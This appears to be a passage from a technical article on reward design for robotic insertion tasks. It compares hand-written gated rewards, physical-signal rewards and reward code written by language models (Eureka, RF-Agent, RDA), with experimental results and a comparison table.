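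The last term rewards depth less when the peg is off to the side and not at all when the rotation error is 1° or more. The full reward also includes penalties for large or abrupt movements and three bonuses of 1 per step for reaching successive depths.

Suppose the hole is 25 mm deep and the peg has the correct rotation. With the team's settings, the two rewards rank these positions differently:

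| Position of the peg | Distance to target | Alignment terms | Depth term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the mouth of the hole, aligned | 25 mm | 1.25 | 0.52 | 1.77 |
| At full depth, 20 mm to the side of the hole | 20 mm | 1.12 | 0.11 | 1.23 |

A reward based on distance is higher at the second position, but the gated reward is higher at the first. An error of 1 mm reduces the depth term by only 10%, although the clearance may be 0.02 mm. The gate doesn't need to be stricter, because a misaligned peg can't enter the hole, so its depth reward can't increase.

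On a simulated hexagonal hole with 0.1 mm of clearance, the policy's success rate stayed near zero with the keypoint reward and reached 98.2% with the gated reward. With the keypoint reward, it rose to 96.5% when the policy first practised with a shallower target. A better training schedule can therefore make up for much of a reward's weakness, at least when the policy receives force readings. Without force readings, the success rate was 70.8% with the gated reward and 45.9% with the keypoint reward and the two-stage schedule.

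The trained policies then ran on a real arm without further training:

| Real-robot test | Successes |
|---|---|
| Four peg shapes, 0.02 mm clearance | 75 of 80 |
| The same test, policies trained without force readings | 45 of 80 |
| Five shapes at four clearances on a standard benchmark, down to 0.02 mm | 20 of 20 |
| USB plug, power plugs, gear and vehicle connectors, all new to the policy | 152 of 160 |

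The force readings come from sensors in the fingertips, and the reward has no force term. In simulation, the exact reward shows which movements led to insertion, and the policy learns which force readings should lead to those movements. Unlike HIL-SERL's image classifier, this reward did not depend on classifying real images.

These success rates depend on someone preparing the task. For the four peg shapes and the eight new parts, the gripper already held the part, and a person had guided the arm to the inserted position so the robot could record the target. The policies can correct some error in that target. When Ma and colleagues shifted the target by 2 to 3 mm, the policy with force readings still succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts.

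### Physical signals on a real robot

When training has to happen on a real arm, the part itself can sometimes provide an exact reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* used an electrical check for a USB plug, which isn't affected by reflections, hidden contacts or slipping in the gripper. But the team could detect a connection automatically for only one of its three connectors. A memory module can be tested similarly, by checking whether the computer recognises it, but running that test after every attempt would take much longer than the attempt itself.

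For the other two connectors, the team compared a dense distance reward with an even simpler one, the pixel difference between the current camera image and a picture of the finished task. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, but with the better of two learning algorithms, both rewards led to success in all 25 test attempts on each connector. When the goal position was off by 1 mm, the success rates on the two connectors were 64% and 76% with the pixel reward, and 60% and 76% with the distance reward.

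In these experiments, a hand-written controller already moved the plug towards the known goal, and the policy only learned corrections to its movements. The results therefore don't show that such small images can resolve a millimetre. Without the controller or demonstrations, no reward led to more than 16% success on either connector. A crude reward may be enough if something else already guides the robot to roughly the right place.

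### Letting a language model write the code

Writing and tuning a formula takes a lot of trial and error, and language models can now do much of this. *Eureka* (2023) gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's code. A person also supplies a fitness function, which measures how well a trained policy does the task. The system then repeats a loop:

1. The language model writes several candidate reward functions.
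2. The system trains a policy with each one and scores it with the fitness function.
3. It adds the best candidate and a summary of its training results to the prompt.
4. The language model writes a new set of candidates based on that feedback.

The system keeps the best reward function found in any round. The loop matters because the first version of the code may not run, or may train a poor policy.

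Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, note that Eureka develops only the best candidate from each round, so it can abandon an idea that needs two or three changes before it works. RF-Agent instead keeps every attempt in a tree, where each branch is a sequence of revisions. To decide which branch to develop, it gives each one the score

$$\tilde Q + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

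Here $\tilde Q$ reflects how well policies from that branch have done, and $N$ is the number of times the system has visited it. The square-root term favours branches with few visits, and $v$ comes from the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. The weight $\lambda$ falls during the search, so the system explores widely at first and later concentrates on what has worked. To create a new candidate, the language model may change the terms or the weights, reuse parts of other successful rewards, reason about the revisions so far, or try something different.

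The team tested the method on 17 simulated tasks. For seven of them, it reports an average score, where 0 is the result of training with the task's sparse metric and 1 is the result of training with the benchmark's human-written reward. The last column is recalculated from the published scores for each task, leaving out one task in which an arm opens a cabinet.

| Author of the reward | Average of seven tasks | Without the cabinet task |
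|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka with GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka with GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent with GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The human reward for the cabinet task scored 0.11, little better than the sparse reward's 0.04. RF-Agent's 0.79 therefore counts as almost 11 on the normalised scale and dominates the average. Without this task, RF-Agent still beats the human rewards, but by about a third. Eureka's results depended heavily on the language model, as the same loop did worse than the experts with the smaller of two 2024 models and better with the larger one.

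### Watching the policy as well as its scores

Statistics can show that a policy fails, but not how. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues (not the RoboReward team) introduced the Reward Design Agent (RDA), which uses a vision-language model to divide the task into subtasks and analyze videos of each trained policy. The model describes what went wrong in each subtask and revises the reward code accordingly.

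In one example, the robot picked up a charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there until the attempt ended. The model attributed this to the reward levelling off near the socket, which gave too little incentive to push. The distance term of the initial reward adds only 0.19 over the last 5 mm. The revised reward has a new term with a length scale of 1 cm, which adds another 0.79 over the same distance once the plug is aligned. A human designer could have made the same correction after watching the robot.

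With GPT-5 writing the code, RDA had an average success rate of 0.90 on 12 ManiSkill tasks, compared with 0.87 for Eureka and 0.74 for the official dense rewards. The lead over Eureka is small, but only RDA solved the charger task. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, RDA's success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's, but its policies followed the instructions more closely. For example, a policy trained with Eureka's reward threw a package to its destination instead of pushing it. A vision-language model judged how closely policies followed the instructions, so those scores may contain errors.

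The search needs a fast simulator. RDA trained policies with 20 candidate rewards for each ManiSkill task, which took 20 to 40 GPU hours. On a single real arm, the same search would take more than three years. Neither RF-Agent nor RDA tested its policies on a real robot.

### What people still have to provide

These systems automate the trial and error, but the code can use only quantities that the simulator measures. RDA prompts the language model not to invent others. If no one has modelled the latch on a memory slot, the language model can't write a reward for closing it.

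The success test also has to be correct. In the charger task, the simulator's test accepts any plug within 5 mm and about 11° of its goal. RDA's generated code gives its largest reward when this test passes, so a plug that stops 4 mm short can receive it. Trying more candidates wouldn't correct this, because the search also uses this test to define success. A person who wants full insertion has to notice the margin and tighten it.

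Automated searches for reward functions can overfit to one training setup, as human designers do. RF-Agent, for example, tried up to 512 rewards per task, all with the same training algorithm.

### Choosing between the four kinds of reward

| | Hand-written code | Code written by a language model | Classifier for one task | General reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Exact positions from a simulator, or a physical signal | A simulator that exposes its state, and a success test | Camera images of success and failure | Images or video, and a written instruction |
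| Human effort | Choosing terms and weights by trial and error | Describing the task and checking the success test | Collecting about 1,200 to 4,500 labelled images per task | Writing an instruction, often with a few demonstrations |
| Precision | Policies worked on real holes with 0.02 mm of clearance | Solved a simulated task with 0.5 mm of clearance, but the test allowed a 5 mm error | Trained reliable policies for real memory modules, with about 2 mm of tolerance | Best balanced accuracy on assembly videos was 0.60 |
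| Transfer | Formula may suit similar parts, but weights may need retuning | Can repeat the search for a new task | Usually needs new images for each connector | Accepts new tasks, with less reliable scores |
| Inspection | People can read and test every term | Also readable, but a person has to review it | People can only test it on examples | Same, although some models also give written reasons |

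The entries in the precision row rest on different kinds of evidence, so they aren't a fair ranking of the four options. The first two columns also leave out the work of building the simulation. That work may be small for a team that already has accurate models of its parts, but a team with only a real robot and a flexible cable can probably collect images for a classifier faster than it can build a simulation.

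Readable code is useful only if somebody checks it. The dense reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* contains two distance terms. With $d$ for the distance to the goal along one axis in metres, and without a tiny constant, they are

$$-100\,d - \frac{0.002}{d}$$

When the plug's distance from the goal shrinks from 10 mm to 1 mm, this sum falls from −1.2 to −2.1, so the published formula penalises getting closer. The second minus sign is probably a misprint, since the trained policies worked. With a plus sign instead, the sum rises from −0.8 to 1.9. A reader can find this mistake with a minute of arithmetic, but finding a similar one in an image classifier would require test images of a plug at both distances.
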